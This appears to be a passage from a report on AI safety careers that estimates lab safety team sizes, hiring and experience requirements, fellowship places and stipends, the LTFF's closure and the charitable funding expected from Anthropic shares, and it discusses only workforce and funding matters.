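| 2023 | 10–40 | 5–20 | 5–20 | Outside estimate of each safety team |
| August 2024 | – | – | 30–50 | The team's own figure |
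| 2025 | 40 | 15, plus 10 in governance | 30, plus 10 in governance | Outside estimate, based partly on published research |

The 2023 ranges are rough inputs to an estimate of what the labs spent on safety. The same estimate put OpenAI's total staff at 1,268, far more than the 770 that The Information reported, so its other figures may also be inaccurate.

DeepMind's own figure of 30 to 50 people is more reliable, but it includes only those working on alignment and dangerous capabilities. It leaves out people who work on the safety of current products or on making models harder to trick. The team reported growing by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to August. At those rates, the team had 22 to 36 people at the end of 2023 and 16 to 26 a year earlier, so the outside estimate of 5 to 20 for 2023 was probably too low.

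For 2025, the estimator used each lab's research agenda and publications to judge how many people worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. He said he might have underestimated Anthropic and DeepMind because both were growing quickly. He left out Anthropic's governance staff and anyone at the labs who spent only part of their time on safety.

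The figure of 40 for Anthropic looks especially low. In early 2025, Shah thought Anthropic's safety team was probably substantially larger than DeepMind's, which had at least 30 people by DeepMind's own count six months earlier. The true figure could plausibly be 60 or more. The table is therefore a poor guide to how much Anthropic's safety team grew, although the team almost certainly grew along with the company.

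Taken at face value, the 2025 figures add up to 105 people at the three labs, or about 10% of the field's estimated 1,100 staff.

### OpenAI grew while its safety staff left

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a co-founder, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI ended the team. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its research teams, a change that had begun weeks earlier. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* says the remaining members reportedly joined other research groups.

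Ending the team may not have cut many jobs, since people who moved to another group kept theirs. Resignations had a larger effect. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). In October, Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, announced that OpenAI was disbanding that team too and moving its staff to other teams (Fortune 2024).

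OpenAI had money and was hiring. Obsolete's *End of an Era* puts its headcount at 1,700 that autumn, nearly 1,000 more than a year before, so the company more than doubled in size while losing about half of its long-term safety researchers. Revenue and investment can pay for safety jobs but do not guarantee that a lab will create or keep them.

The number of people who left can be estimated only roughly. Shah thought OpenAI's safety team had probably been about as large as DeepMind's before the departures. That would mean 22 to 36 people at the start of 2024, of whom 11 to 18 left and about as many stayed. Replacing everyone who left would have created 11 to 18 vacancies, some of which might have suited juniors. But the outside estimate of 15 technical staff in 2025 is within the range for those who stayed, which suggests that OpenAI replaced few of those who left, at least in the same kind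 of work.

In early 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that over the previous year it had seen fewer safety-relevant job postings at OpenAI and more at Google DeepMind. It gave no numbers for either company.

But OpenAI may hire through adverts that it leaves open for years. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), based on a tracker of company job pages, lists an advert for a researcher in robustness and safety training that had been open for 3.2 years by August 2026, and one for an alignment researcher that had been open for two years. OpenAI must have posted the first around mid-2023, and it was still open more than two years after OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team.

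FirstIn takes such long vacancies as a sign that the standard is high, the pay is wrong or candidates are refusing. A large employer could also use one advert to hire several people in succession, and a count of new postings would then count that advert once, in 2023, and miss the later hires. The drop that 80,000 Hours saw is therefore weaker evidence of reduced hiring than the departures are.

### Growth and hiring rounds at DeepMind

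DeepMind's growth figures support the other half of the shift that 80,000 Hours saw. Its safety team grew from 16–26 people at the end of 2022 to 30–50 in August 2024, a net gain of about 9 to 14 people a year. SignalFire's retention figure for the whole of DeepMind implies that about 12% of staff leave each year. If the safety team lost people at that rate, replacing them would add three to five hires a year, for a total of roughly 12 to 19. If 6% to 30% of those hires were early-career, the team took on between one and six such people a year.

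These jobs appear unevenly through the year. In February 2025 the team invited applications for research scientists and research engineers, prioritizing engineers for its first batch of hires. It accepted applications until at least the end of that month and did not expect to run another public round that year. Someone who finished a degree that summer might therefore have found no public vacancy on the team until 2026, even though the team described people as by far its scarcest resource.

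*We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) announced that the team was recruiting again across all its areas of work. Farquhar and Shah expect more of that work to involve putting research into practice. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Shah had similarly said that the bigger challenge was implementing safety work within a company's competing constraints. A shift towards implementation should favour people with engineering skills over those whose main strength is theory.

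### Reorganisations in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one vice-president, Mia Glaese, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the company. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this merger as the second of its kind in less than two years.

A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied the report. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says that in both accounts senior staff in different teams now handle subjects such as biological risk and cyber-attacks, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. The change is not evidence of fewer openings, though it may affect how well OpenAI manages risk.

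DeepMind's safety work has also spread beyond a single team, because more people are doing it. In 2024, Shah's team did much of the work on the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for detecting and limiting severe risks from its models. By July 2026, a huge number of teams across Google were involved, according to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026). Counting only the original team would miss that growth. At OpenAI, a count based on team names could record people as having left when they had only changed managers. No estimate of team sizes in 2026 corrects for either problem.

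### What the 645 lab postings were for

The three-year job-board data contain 645 postings at AI labs, about 18 a month. The analyst counted six companies as labs: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. Anthropic had 253 of the postings, or 39%.

| Skill tag | Anthropic (253) | Other labs (392) | All labs (645) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | 115 (45.5%) | 199 (51%) | 314 (48.7%) |
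| Software engineering | 105 (41.5%) | 148 (38%) | 253 (39.2%) |
| Research | 99 (39.1%) | 140 (36%) | 239 (37.1%) |

Information security staff protect a company's models and systems from theft and attack. Labs accounted for 18% of all postings in the data, but 46% of those tagged for information security and only 15% of those tagged for research. In the same three years, nonprofits posted 205 research roles and universities 196, so each posted nearly as many as all six labs combined.

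Of the 239 research jobs at the labs, 52 were also tagged as security. Excluding those leaves 187, or about five a month across six companies. In addition, 111 of the 239 also called for software engineering, so as few as 76 may have had neither an engineering nor a security tag. If labs advertised 100 more roles with the same mix of skills, only 37 would be research jobs, and perhaps 12 would suit a researcher without engineering or security skills.

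The published figures are not broken down by year, so they cannot show whether lab research postings rose or whether security roles accounted for most of any increase. They also include jobs outside the core safety teams. The Google total, for example, includes jobs outside DeepMind, such as a product manager for AI security and a policy specialist for AI transparency.

Many of the research postings seem to have been for jobs outside the labs' technical safety teams. Labs posted about 80 research roles a year, while the 2025 headcount found only 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta. If each posting had led to one hire on those teams, they would have hired almost as many people each year as they had in 2025. By comparison, DeepMind's team grew by 39% in 2023. The headcount is probably too low, which may explain some of the gap, but the job board also seems to define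 safety work more broadly.

### How much experience the labs ask for

In July 2026 Google required at least three years' experience for a research engineer job on DeepMind's safety team. The experience could be in software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research, so time spent on a relevant PhD may count. Candidates also needed to have worked with research teams and to have a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience. Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) lists a salary of $174,000 to $253,000, plus a bonus and shares.

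80,000 Hours would call a job that requires three years of experience junior, but the AIS Hiring Snapshot figures would not count it as early-career. Someone early in their career could qualify for it, but most people looking for a first job would not.

Farquhar and Shah describe the standard more loosely. They want people who take the risks of AGI seriously, work well in a team and act on their own initiative. They say some roles depend more on engineering than on research experience. In 2025 the team did not expect engineers to have a PhD, and would accept research scientists without one if they could show comparable skill. Neither account explains how strictly recruiters apply the three-year minimum.

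DeepMind's selection process starts with a CV and a short note, followed by a brief screening interview, about four longer interviews and a final round to match candidates with teams. It usually takes at least a couple of months. Candidates may use AI coding agents in every engineering interview, and Farquhar and Shah expect most who choose not to will fail. This could help beginners who work well with such tools, but it could also favour experienced engineers, who are better at spotting an agent's mistakes. DeepMind has not published results that would show which effect is larger.

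AIS Hiring Snapshot found that about 6% of all the jobs on Anthropic's job page in June 2026 were early-career. This is still the best available figure on seniority at Anthropic, but the share for its safety teams alone could be higher or lower.

Labs also often recruit under job titles that don't indicate a level. Farquhar and Shah, for instance, think of their openings as "member of technical staff" positions. The snapshot would usually leave such a job unclassified, even if the lab would hire a recent graduate. The true early-career share at labs is therefore probably above 6%, though nobody knows by how much.

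### Ways in before a permanent job

Some people work with a lab's safety staff before applying for a permanent post. DeepMind takes interns in its safety work, but at least one 2024 intern was already first author on a well-known paper about the weaknesses of safety training. Such an internship suits a PhD student with published research better than someone with no research record.

Advising outside researchers reaches more people than hiring does. In the year to early 2025, around ten members of DeepMind's safety team supervised about 50 people from outside the company, some through MATS, and those people produced about 25 papers. Farquhar and Shah report that many people the team has advised now work full-time in safety, at DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere.

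The team itself was probably hiring only 12 to 19 people a year, so most of the fifty people each year had to find work elsewhere. Farquhar and Shah do not say how many got jobs, or how many already had enough experience to be hired without this help. The labs also run their own fellowships, and Anthropic has hired some of its fellows full-time.

Heidecke joined OpenAI as an AI safety analyst in 2021 and was promoted to head of safety systems three years later. Whether the analyst job was an entry-level start depends on his experience before 2021, and one career is little evidence of how often labs train beginners.

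### What the labs do not publish

The labs do not publish safety hires by level of experience, so outsiders cannot tell how many juniors Anthropic hired as it grew in 2023, or whether OpenAI replaced the people who left in 2024 with experienced researchers. Changes in total staff numbers don't show this, because a team that replaces five senior people with five juniors stays the same size.

Public records could fill part of the gap. A researcher could collect the names on each lab's safety papers, look up when each person joined and count their years of earlier work. This would work best for research scientists but would miss many of the engineers who build safeguards into products, because DeepMind, for one, usually does not publish that work.

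## Fellowships and small grants after 2023

In March 2025 Anthropic started its fellowship as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. By autumn 2026 more than 200 had taken part, according to Anthropic's call for its January cohort. MATS, an older and larger programme, had trained 446 people when it advertised its summer 2026 cohort, and by August 2026 it put the total at over 630. A newcomer who would have asked the LTFF for six months' pay in 2022 can now apply to many programmes that offer a stipend, a mentor and a fixed end date.

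Competition for these places is severe. MATS accepted a third of applicants in summer 2022, its first open round. In summer 2026 it offered places to 126 of 2,203 applicants (5.7%), according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Anthropic's fellowship is more selective. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* reports more than 2,000 applications for 32 places in the autumn 2025 cohort, an acceptance rate of at most 1.6%.

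### Places, applications and pay

The table covers the main programmes with published figures. A dash marks a missing figure. MATS application numbers count completed applications and come from its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

| Programme and cohort | Places | Applications | Length | Stipend | Paid by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2024 | – | 1,184 | – | – | Donors |
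| MATS, winter 2024–25 | – | 878 | – | – | Donors |
| MATS, summer 2025 | about 100 | 1,454 | – | – | Donors |
| MATS, winter 2026 | about 80 | 1,296 | – | – | Donors |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 126 offers | 2,210 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | Donors |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | – | – | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | Donors |
| MATS, winter 2027 | – | – | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | Donors |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | 10–15 planned | – | 6 months | – | Anthropic |
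| Anthropic, autumn 2025 | 32 | over 2,000 | – | – | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, 2026 | about 150 | – | 4 months | $3,850 a week | Anthropic |
| Astra, January 2026 | – | – | 5 months | $8,400 a month | Constellation |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | – | – | 21 weeks | – | OpenAI |
| LASR Labs, summer 2027 | – | – | 13 weeks | £15,000 | – |
| Pivotal, 2024 | 15 | – | – | – | – |
| Pivotal, 2025 | 38 | – | – | – | – |
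| Cooperative AI PhD fellowship, 2026 | 14 | 240 | – | – | Cooperative AI Foundation |
| Cooperative AI research fellowship, Cape Town | 10 | about 1,000 | 3 months | – | Cooperative AI Foundation |

Some of these figures are estimates. MATS accepted about 7% of completed applications for summer 2025, which implies about 100 places. Its alumni total rose from 446 to 527 before it advertised its autumn 2026 cohort, so the winter cohort in between had about 80 fellows. Anthropic's total of more than 200, minus its two 2025 cohorts, leaves about 150 for 2026, provided it ran no other cohorts in 2025.

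The largest gaps in the published figures are for Astra and OpenAI. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists the stipend and about $15,000 a month for computing, but not the cohort size. OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April as a pilot with a monthly stipend, computing support and desks at Constellation, but did not give the number of places.

The two small Cooperative AI programmes study how AI systems interact with one another and with people. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports that applications rose 35% in a year. The Cape Town programme accepted about one applicant in 100, according to the foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

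### How many places there are in a year

A partial count for 2026 comes to about 450 people. MATS added at least 184 in its winter and summer cohorts, and its autumn cohort probably had around 100, the usual size. The rest are Anthropic's 150 and the 14 Cooperative AI PhD fellows.

That total leaves out Astra and OpenAI, partly to avoid counting fellows twice. Some Astra mentors at OpenAI or Anthropic take fellows through their own company's programme, which the company runs with Constellation, so the same fellow could appear on two lists. The total also counts places, and more than 10% of fellows go on to do another fellowship, so the number of individual fellows is somewhat lower.

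In 2025, MATS's summer cohort and the Anthropic and Pivotal fellowships had about 180 places in total. MATS and Anthropic together grew from about 225 places in 2025 to about 435 in 2026, assuming MATS's 2025 winter cohort had about 80 fellows, as its 2026 winter cohort did.

The 450 is less than a quarter of the 2,000 to 2,500 technical fellows whom *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts will finish in 2026. The rest would have to come from small programmes, in about 50 to 70 cohorts of 30 fellows each. That is possible if the forecast includes short and part-time programmes, but those may not pay enough to live on. For governance and policy, the same review counts 15 to 20 fellowships and gives a rough guess that their graduates number in the mid-hundreds each year.

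Either figure is far above the estimated 93 early-career jobs a year in the whole field, but fellowships are short. The 435 places at MATS and Anthropic amount to about 112 years of full-time work. About three-quarters of MATS fellows stay on for another 6 to 12 months, which adds between 105 and 215 years of work for one year's cohorts.

### Who gets a place

Most programmes say they do not require a PhD or earlier safety research. But *Roadmap through AI safety programs* reports, from anecdotal evidence, that the median person accepted to a full-time fellowship has at least one first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference, or something equivalent. Anthropic designed its pilot mainly for mid-career technical professionals changing fields, so calling all 450 places "early-career" would be wrong.

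MATS has the best available data on who applies. The share of its applicants with doctorates rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2026, then fell to 8% in summer 2026. MATS concludes that its applicants are becoming less formally credentialed, but much of the drop probably comes from missing answers. The four education levels add up to only 75% for the summer 2026 cohort, compared with 98% or more for every earlier one.

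In the summer 2026 selection, a language model first screened out applicants who were clearly below the minimum, leaving 1,991. Language models then scored the remaining applicants against written criteria, and 804 people went on to apply to particular mentors. Mentors ranked 189 of them, made offers to 126 and put 63 on a waiting list. The offer rate was higher in empirical research (107 of 1,683 applicants) than in policy (17 of 445), though people could apply to several tracks.

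The 63 people on the waiting list are a rare direct measure of unmet demand, since mentors had reviewed each one and thought them worth ranking. Stipends and computing for all 63 would have cost about $1.7 million, not including housing, meals and staff. The mentors may not have had time for them, however.

Selection is also noisy. In three cohorts, information from the application explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows, according to MATS (2026). Scores on a standard coding test predicted admission but not later performance. Many applicants who narrowly missed admission would therefore probably have done as well as those who narrowly got in, so applying again is reasonable. Returning applicants do better in selection than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them pass the early stages.

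Programmes also differ in whom they can accept. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, who need the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada. MATS and Astra help with visas.

Fixed application deadlines are a further obstacle, which small grants with rolling applications mostly avoided. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists closing dates of 6 September for MATS, 13 September for ERA in Cambridge and 20 September for LASR Labs, all for programmes starting that winter. Someone who began looking in October 2026 had missed all three, but Anthropic was still taking applications for January until 18 October. The next LASR Labs cohort starts in June 2027.

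### Who pays for the places

Donors pay for MATS, and Open Philanthropy was its first large donor. Labs pay for their own fellows, so a drop in philanthropic funding like that of 2023 would not directly affect about a third of the 450 places.

Lab fellowships are also expensive. An Anthropic fellow receives $3,850 a week, or about $67,000 over four months, and computing adds roughly $15,000 a month, or another $60,000. At those rates, 150 fellows cost about $19 million, more than half of what the LTFF gave out in its entire existence (just under $35 million).

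A MATS fellow in summer 2026 received a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, plus housing, meals and travel. According to MATS, the stipend rises 28% to $19,200 for winter 2027. More generous terms mean fewer places if a donor's budget stays the same, but MATS has also been adding cohorts. With the autumn cohort, 2026 was its first year with three.

### Grants that pay a supervisor

Other research funding reaches junior researchers indirectly. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a call for technical safety research proposals and planned to spend about $40 million over five months. The grants could cover anything from computing costs to the launch of a new organisation. A professor or research director typically receives such a grant and then decides whether to spend it on a student, a postdoc, an experienced engineer or computing.

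How many first jobs this creates depends on how much of the $40 million goes to juniors, which nobody has published. A quarter of it would pay for 100 of them for one year at $100,000 each. Those posts would also come late, because many American departments have already made their doctoral offers by April, when the call closed. A professor with a new grant might not be able to bring in a student until autumn 2026.

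Open Philanthropy's career-transition grants go directly to individuals who have a plan for graduate study, an unpaid internship or a period of independent study, and recipients don't need an employer. This makes them the closest equivalent at a large funder to the LTFF's small grants.

OpenAI announced its $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants in December 2023, five months before it ended the Superalignment team. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, split evenly between a stipend and research costs. The full $10 million would have funded at most 66 fellowships.

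Government schemes mostly fund institutions. The UK institute opened its systemic safety grants in October 2024 with £4 million for about 20 projects, at up to £200,000 each. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, with £15 million and grants of up to £1 million. After university overheads, a £200,000 grant might pay for one postdoctoral researcher for a year or two, so the first scheme could have created perhaps 20 junior posts if every project hired someone. New graduates would have had to wait for the universities to advertise those posts.

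### What replaces the LTFF

When the LTFF's managers announced its closure in August 2026, the fund was short of people willing to run it but still had about $3.7 million. That would have lasted more than seven months at the 2023–24 rate of spending, whereas in July 2023 the fund had enough for about one month.

One of the managers, speaking only for themselves, explains the decision in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. In their view, people judge grants best if they spend most of their time doing research or running organisations, but a stream of small grants needs somebody's full attention. The managers also had other projects they thought more valuable. Unusual grants, including those to individuals, took disproportionate time and exposed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses the fund, to legal and reputational risk.

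The manager adds that the LTFF had few competitors in 2017, and that other grantmakers now run large programmes, including career-transition grants. These programmes make the closure less damaging than it would have been in 2023. They don't help everyone, since a funder with a large programme may still not want to pay an unknown person $10,000.

About a quarter of the balance, $0.9 million, goes to the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), led by Lowe Lundin. TAIF keeps the feature that mattered most to newcomers, which is that anyone can apply for a small individual grant at any time, without an introduction. But at the LTFF's average of $42,000 per grant, the $0.9 million would fund only about 21 grants, so TAIF's usefulness depends on how much other donors give.

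The old managers keep control of the other $2.8 million or so, for existing applicants and similar projects. They plan to distribute most of it through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that Habryka started. Its first round is expected to give out $15 million to $25 million, with money from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, a smaller AI fund and several anonymous donors. Further rounds should follow about every three months.

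The Commons uses the method the Survival and Flourishing Fund developed. Evaluators rank projects by priority, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Funders who want to support the same project share the cost in proportion to how much they are giving. One application can reach several funders. In 2023, by contrast, few of the LTFF's better applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy.

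Individuals are eligible for Commons funding, but their share of the money is unknown. The LTFF paid about 38 grants a quarter in 2023–24, at $38,000 each. To match a single quarter of those grants, the Commons would need to spend about 7% of a $20 million round. It could easily exceed that share, but it could also fall short, because evaluators have limited time and a $38,000 project competes for it with organisations asking for $1 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, using the same method, gave nearly all its money to organisations.

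An unknown applicant may face another disadvantage. One reader of the announcement pointed out that because the field is so small, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating the money. The LTFF and the Future Fund's regranting programme had the same problem.

TAIF is the simpler place to seek a first grant, but the Commons has much more money. People who already had an application with the LTFF need to reapply to the Commons only if they refused to let the fund share it. The LTFF's old managers are still considering live applications.

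### A place today, a job seeker later

A fellowship place is an opening when the programme advertises it. Some months later, the fellow is looking for a job, often competing with people who never had a fellowship. The MATS summer 2026 cohort shows how much fellowships can add to this competition.

Suppose 120 people took up places in June 2026. At MATS's usual rate, 90 stay for an extension and 30 start looking for work in September. About 80% of those who apply for an extension get one, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Extensions begin about two weeks after the main programme and last 6 to 12 months, so these 90 people finish between March and September 2027. All 120 places count as openings in 2026, but three-quarters of the participants don't start looking for work until 2027.

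MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field. At that rate, 90 of the 120 would find work in AI safety and 30 would leave. The rate is probably too high, because the alumni survey is voluntary and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni are more likely to answer. MATS advises treating the results as an upper bound. If a third of alumni did not answer and only half of those stayed in the field, the true rate would be 67%, or 80 of the 120.

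The published rate also used to be higher, at about 80% for people who took part before 2025. If around 200 of the 446 earlier alumni were fellows in 2025, and the rate for the older ones is still 80%, then the rate for the 2025 cohorts is about 69%. The drop may be due to their having had less time to find work, a change in what counts as the field, or a tighter job market.

Other programmes report similar placement rates, with similar problems. Constellation says over 80% of Astra's first cohort work full-time in AI safety. During the programme, one fellow, Michael Chen, worked with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and he joined its policy team immediately afterwards. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the average fellowship probably does not do much better than 80%, and short or remote ones probably do worse. Placement rates do not show how much a fellowship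 helped, because someone with a first-author paper might have found a safety job anyway.

If 75% of participants go on to work in the field, MATS's three 2026 cohorts would add about 210 people, or about two-thirds of the estimated 308 hires a year at all levels of experience from 2022 to 2025. That is hard to believe for one programme, so at least one of the figures must be misleading. The field may be much larger than the headcount suggests, or hiring may have sped up in 2026. "Working in the field" also includes doctoral students, people on individual grants and people in their second fellowship, none of whom fills a job vacancy.

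More than 35% of Anthropic's fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full-time. Over 40% received offers, according to its job advert, while *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) gives a range of 25% to 50% for earlier cohorts. If 35% of the 150 fellows of 2026 join, nearly 100 will need to find something else. Over 65% of all fellows have published work from the programme, so they will be strong competitors for junior research posts.

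Fellowships also create some employers. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an organisation, such as Apollo Research. But a new organisation needs funding and time before it can hire, and its first hires are seldom beginners.

Another response is to keep people in programmes for longer. The new MATS Residency lasts 6 to 24 months and pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, according to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. Larkin puts the intake at up to 30 people a year. Only a few of the hundreds who finish fellowships each year can therefore get a place. The residency can replace a first job for former fellows with a research agenda, but it postpones their job search by up to two years.

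Because of the delay, the apparent effect of a funding change depends on when it is measured. If donors doubled MATS's budget, newcomers would have more places to apply for within months, and junior job seekers would face more competition up to 15 months after each new cohort started. If donors cut the budget, the number of places would fall first. Competition for jobs would ease about a year later, too late to help the people who had missed a place.

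## Donations from AI company shares

The next large increase in funding for fellowships and nonprofits may come from people who own shares in AI companies. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports a May 2026 estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. One per cent of that would roughly match what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025. But many of Anthropic's staff cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the money then has to go through several more people or organisations before it pays salaries.

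### The sums at Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic opened a tender offer, an organised sale in which current and former staff could sell up to $6 billion of their shares. Investors had just valued the company at $380 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. The $6 billion is a poor guide to donations because it was a ceiling on sales. Buyers reportedly struggled to find staff willing to sell, and those who sold could keep the cash.

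Anthropic listed on the stock market in November. Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The table shows what the main promises are worth at that price. The two staff figures come from a TechCrunch estimate made at $95 a share, scaled down to $83.

| Promise | Size | Value at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
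| Founders' pledge | 80% of about 1.69 billion shares | $112 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares (5% of the company) | $70 billion |
| Company match of staff donations | 1 or 3 shares for each share pledged | $46 billion |
| Staff pledges | About half of staff take part | $20 billion |

Under the match, Anthropic adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. The added shares are Class N stock, which has no voting rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They generally turn into ordinary shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a charity should lose little by receiving them instead of ordinary shares.

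TechCrunch's original figures, $23 billion from staff and $53 billion from the company, imply an average match of 2.3 to 1. About two-thirds of the pledged shares must qualify for the higher matching rate to produce that average, so most of the money belongs to people who joined early. Anthropic has 5,300 employees. If half of them made all the pledges, they pledged an average of nearly $9 million each before the match. A few hundred early staff probably account for much of the total.

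The pledges by Anthropic's founders are worth more because the company's value has risen. Transformer valued the pledges at $37.8 billion in March, and Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued them at $79.4 billion in October. In its stock market filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided on the timing, amounts or recipients.

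The founders would lose little control by donating shares. Together they hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share, and a founder can give away up to 98% of the Class A stock he or she owned when Anthropic listed and still take part in that vote.

The Public Benefit Fund may do less for AI safety nonprofits than its size suggests. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) describes it as a company wholly owned by Anthropic that can give to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Anthropic has mentioned the effects of AI on workers as one possible use of the fund. It also said that much of its public-benefit work, including safety research, would stay inside the company. The staff donations probably matter more than the fund to someone seeking a first job at an independent organisation.

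### Pledged, transferred and spent

The founders' $112 billion is only a pledge. According to Canelakes, Anthropic has already contributed the 846.8 million shares to the Public Benefit Fund, although Pollard still described this as a plan a day earlier. Either way, the shares remain with a company Anthropic owns, and Anthropic has announced no timetable for giving them out.

Staff pledges are harder to classify. Some staff use donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts. The donor gives up the money or shares at once but recommends later which charities should receive them, so no working charity can spend them yet. TechCrunch's estimate does not separate shares already in these accounts from shares that staff have only promised.

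Anthropic's known payouts came from the company itself. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The group may have used some of the money to hire policy staff. Anthropic also promised $50 million to charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to recipients including a food bank and a winter shelter.

The clearest link between Anthropic's giving and early-career work is Claude Corps, a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits to help those organizations use AI. The company pledged $150 million to it in June. The positions are not in AI safety, and the pledge is separate from the staff donations.

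Staff donations are difficult to trace to particular hires. METR's *Why donate?*, for example, explains that gifts made through the platform every.org reach METR in batches, with no restriction on their use. The same problem arises when a grantmaker pools several donors' money, because an organisation that uses its grant to hire two researchers can't tell whose money pays which one.

Some hiring may also have come before the donations. In late July 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said the organization might grow a lot, partly to "spend faster in response to these trends". That month it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion because it expected much more future funding for similar work. In August it committed $352 million to AI safety, security and field-building. This timing is consistent with hiring ahead of donations, though Berger's quoted remark does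 not mention AI safety.

If expected donations did encourage the August grants, some people were hired that autumn because of shares that nobody could yet sell, and their employers partly depend on the share price. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimated the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and reported that it depended on two stock market listings.

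### From a share to a salary

An employee has to earn shares before donating them. Technology companies commonly release shares over about four years, a process called vesting, and employees who leave early lose the shares that haven't vested. The employee then needs a way to sell or give away the shares, such as a tender offer or a stock market listing.

After a company lists, a lock-up further delays donations by preventing insiders from selling or giving away most of their shares. For most holders at Anthropic, it lasts up to 180 days from 18 November 2026, so it should end by 17 May 2027, or sooner if the company publishes its first-quarter results early enough. The founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, until 18 November 2027, although they may be able to sell or give away some shares after about 180 days.

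The later steps have no fixed dates. The table gives a fast and a slower estimate for each.

| Step after the lock-up | Fast | Slower | Where the money can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor recommends a gift from a donor-advised fund | 1 week | 3 months | Donor puts off the decision |
| Grantmaker decides | 2 weeks | 2 months | It rejects the proposal or prefers another cause |
| Organisation sets its budget | No delay | 2 months | It builds reserves, buys computing or hires a senior person |
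| Advert stays open | 3 weeks | 6 weeks | Employer withdraws the role |
| Interviews and notice period | 2 weeks | 2 months | Candidate declines or cannot get a visa |
| Total | 8 weeks | 10.5 months | |

The grantmaker's times are based on Coefficient Giving's 12-day approval and the LTFF's average wait in 2023. The advert times are based on the specialist job board's closing data. The other figures are guesses.

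On these assumptions, the first salaries funded by shares released in mid-May would start between mid-July 2027 and early April 2028. Students who graduate in summer 2027 may find few of the new jobs open when they start looking, while those who graduate a year later have a better chance of finding one.

Money from the February tender offer could have arrived already. If sellers had their cash by the end of March 2026, the same delays would put the first salaries between late May 2026 and mid-February 2027. If staff had donated even 1% of the offer's $6 billion ceiling, that $60 million would have exceeded the LTFF's total grants since 2017.

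Money could wait longest in donor-advised funds, because these accounts have no annual payout requirement. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a provider of such accounts that works with Anthropic, expects younger AI donors to give quickly. David Callahan, founder of the publication Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that many very rich people give little at first because they are busy and need time to decide. Nash has a commercial interest in the accounts, but many Anthropic staff do have an unusual reason to hurry, because they expect AI to transform the world soon, and money for safety may be worth less afterwards.

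Choosing a charity can also delay donations. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems* warns that every organisation may start pitching Anthropic staff directly, and that some may resort to dishonest fundraising. Staff with demanding jobs would have little time to judge so many requests, and organisations whose leaders have friends at Anthropic would have an advantage.

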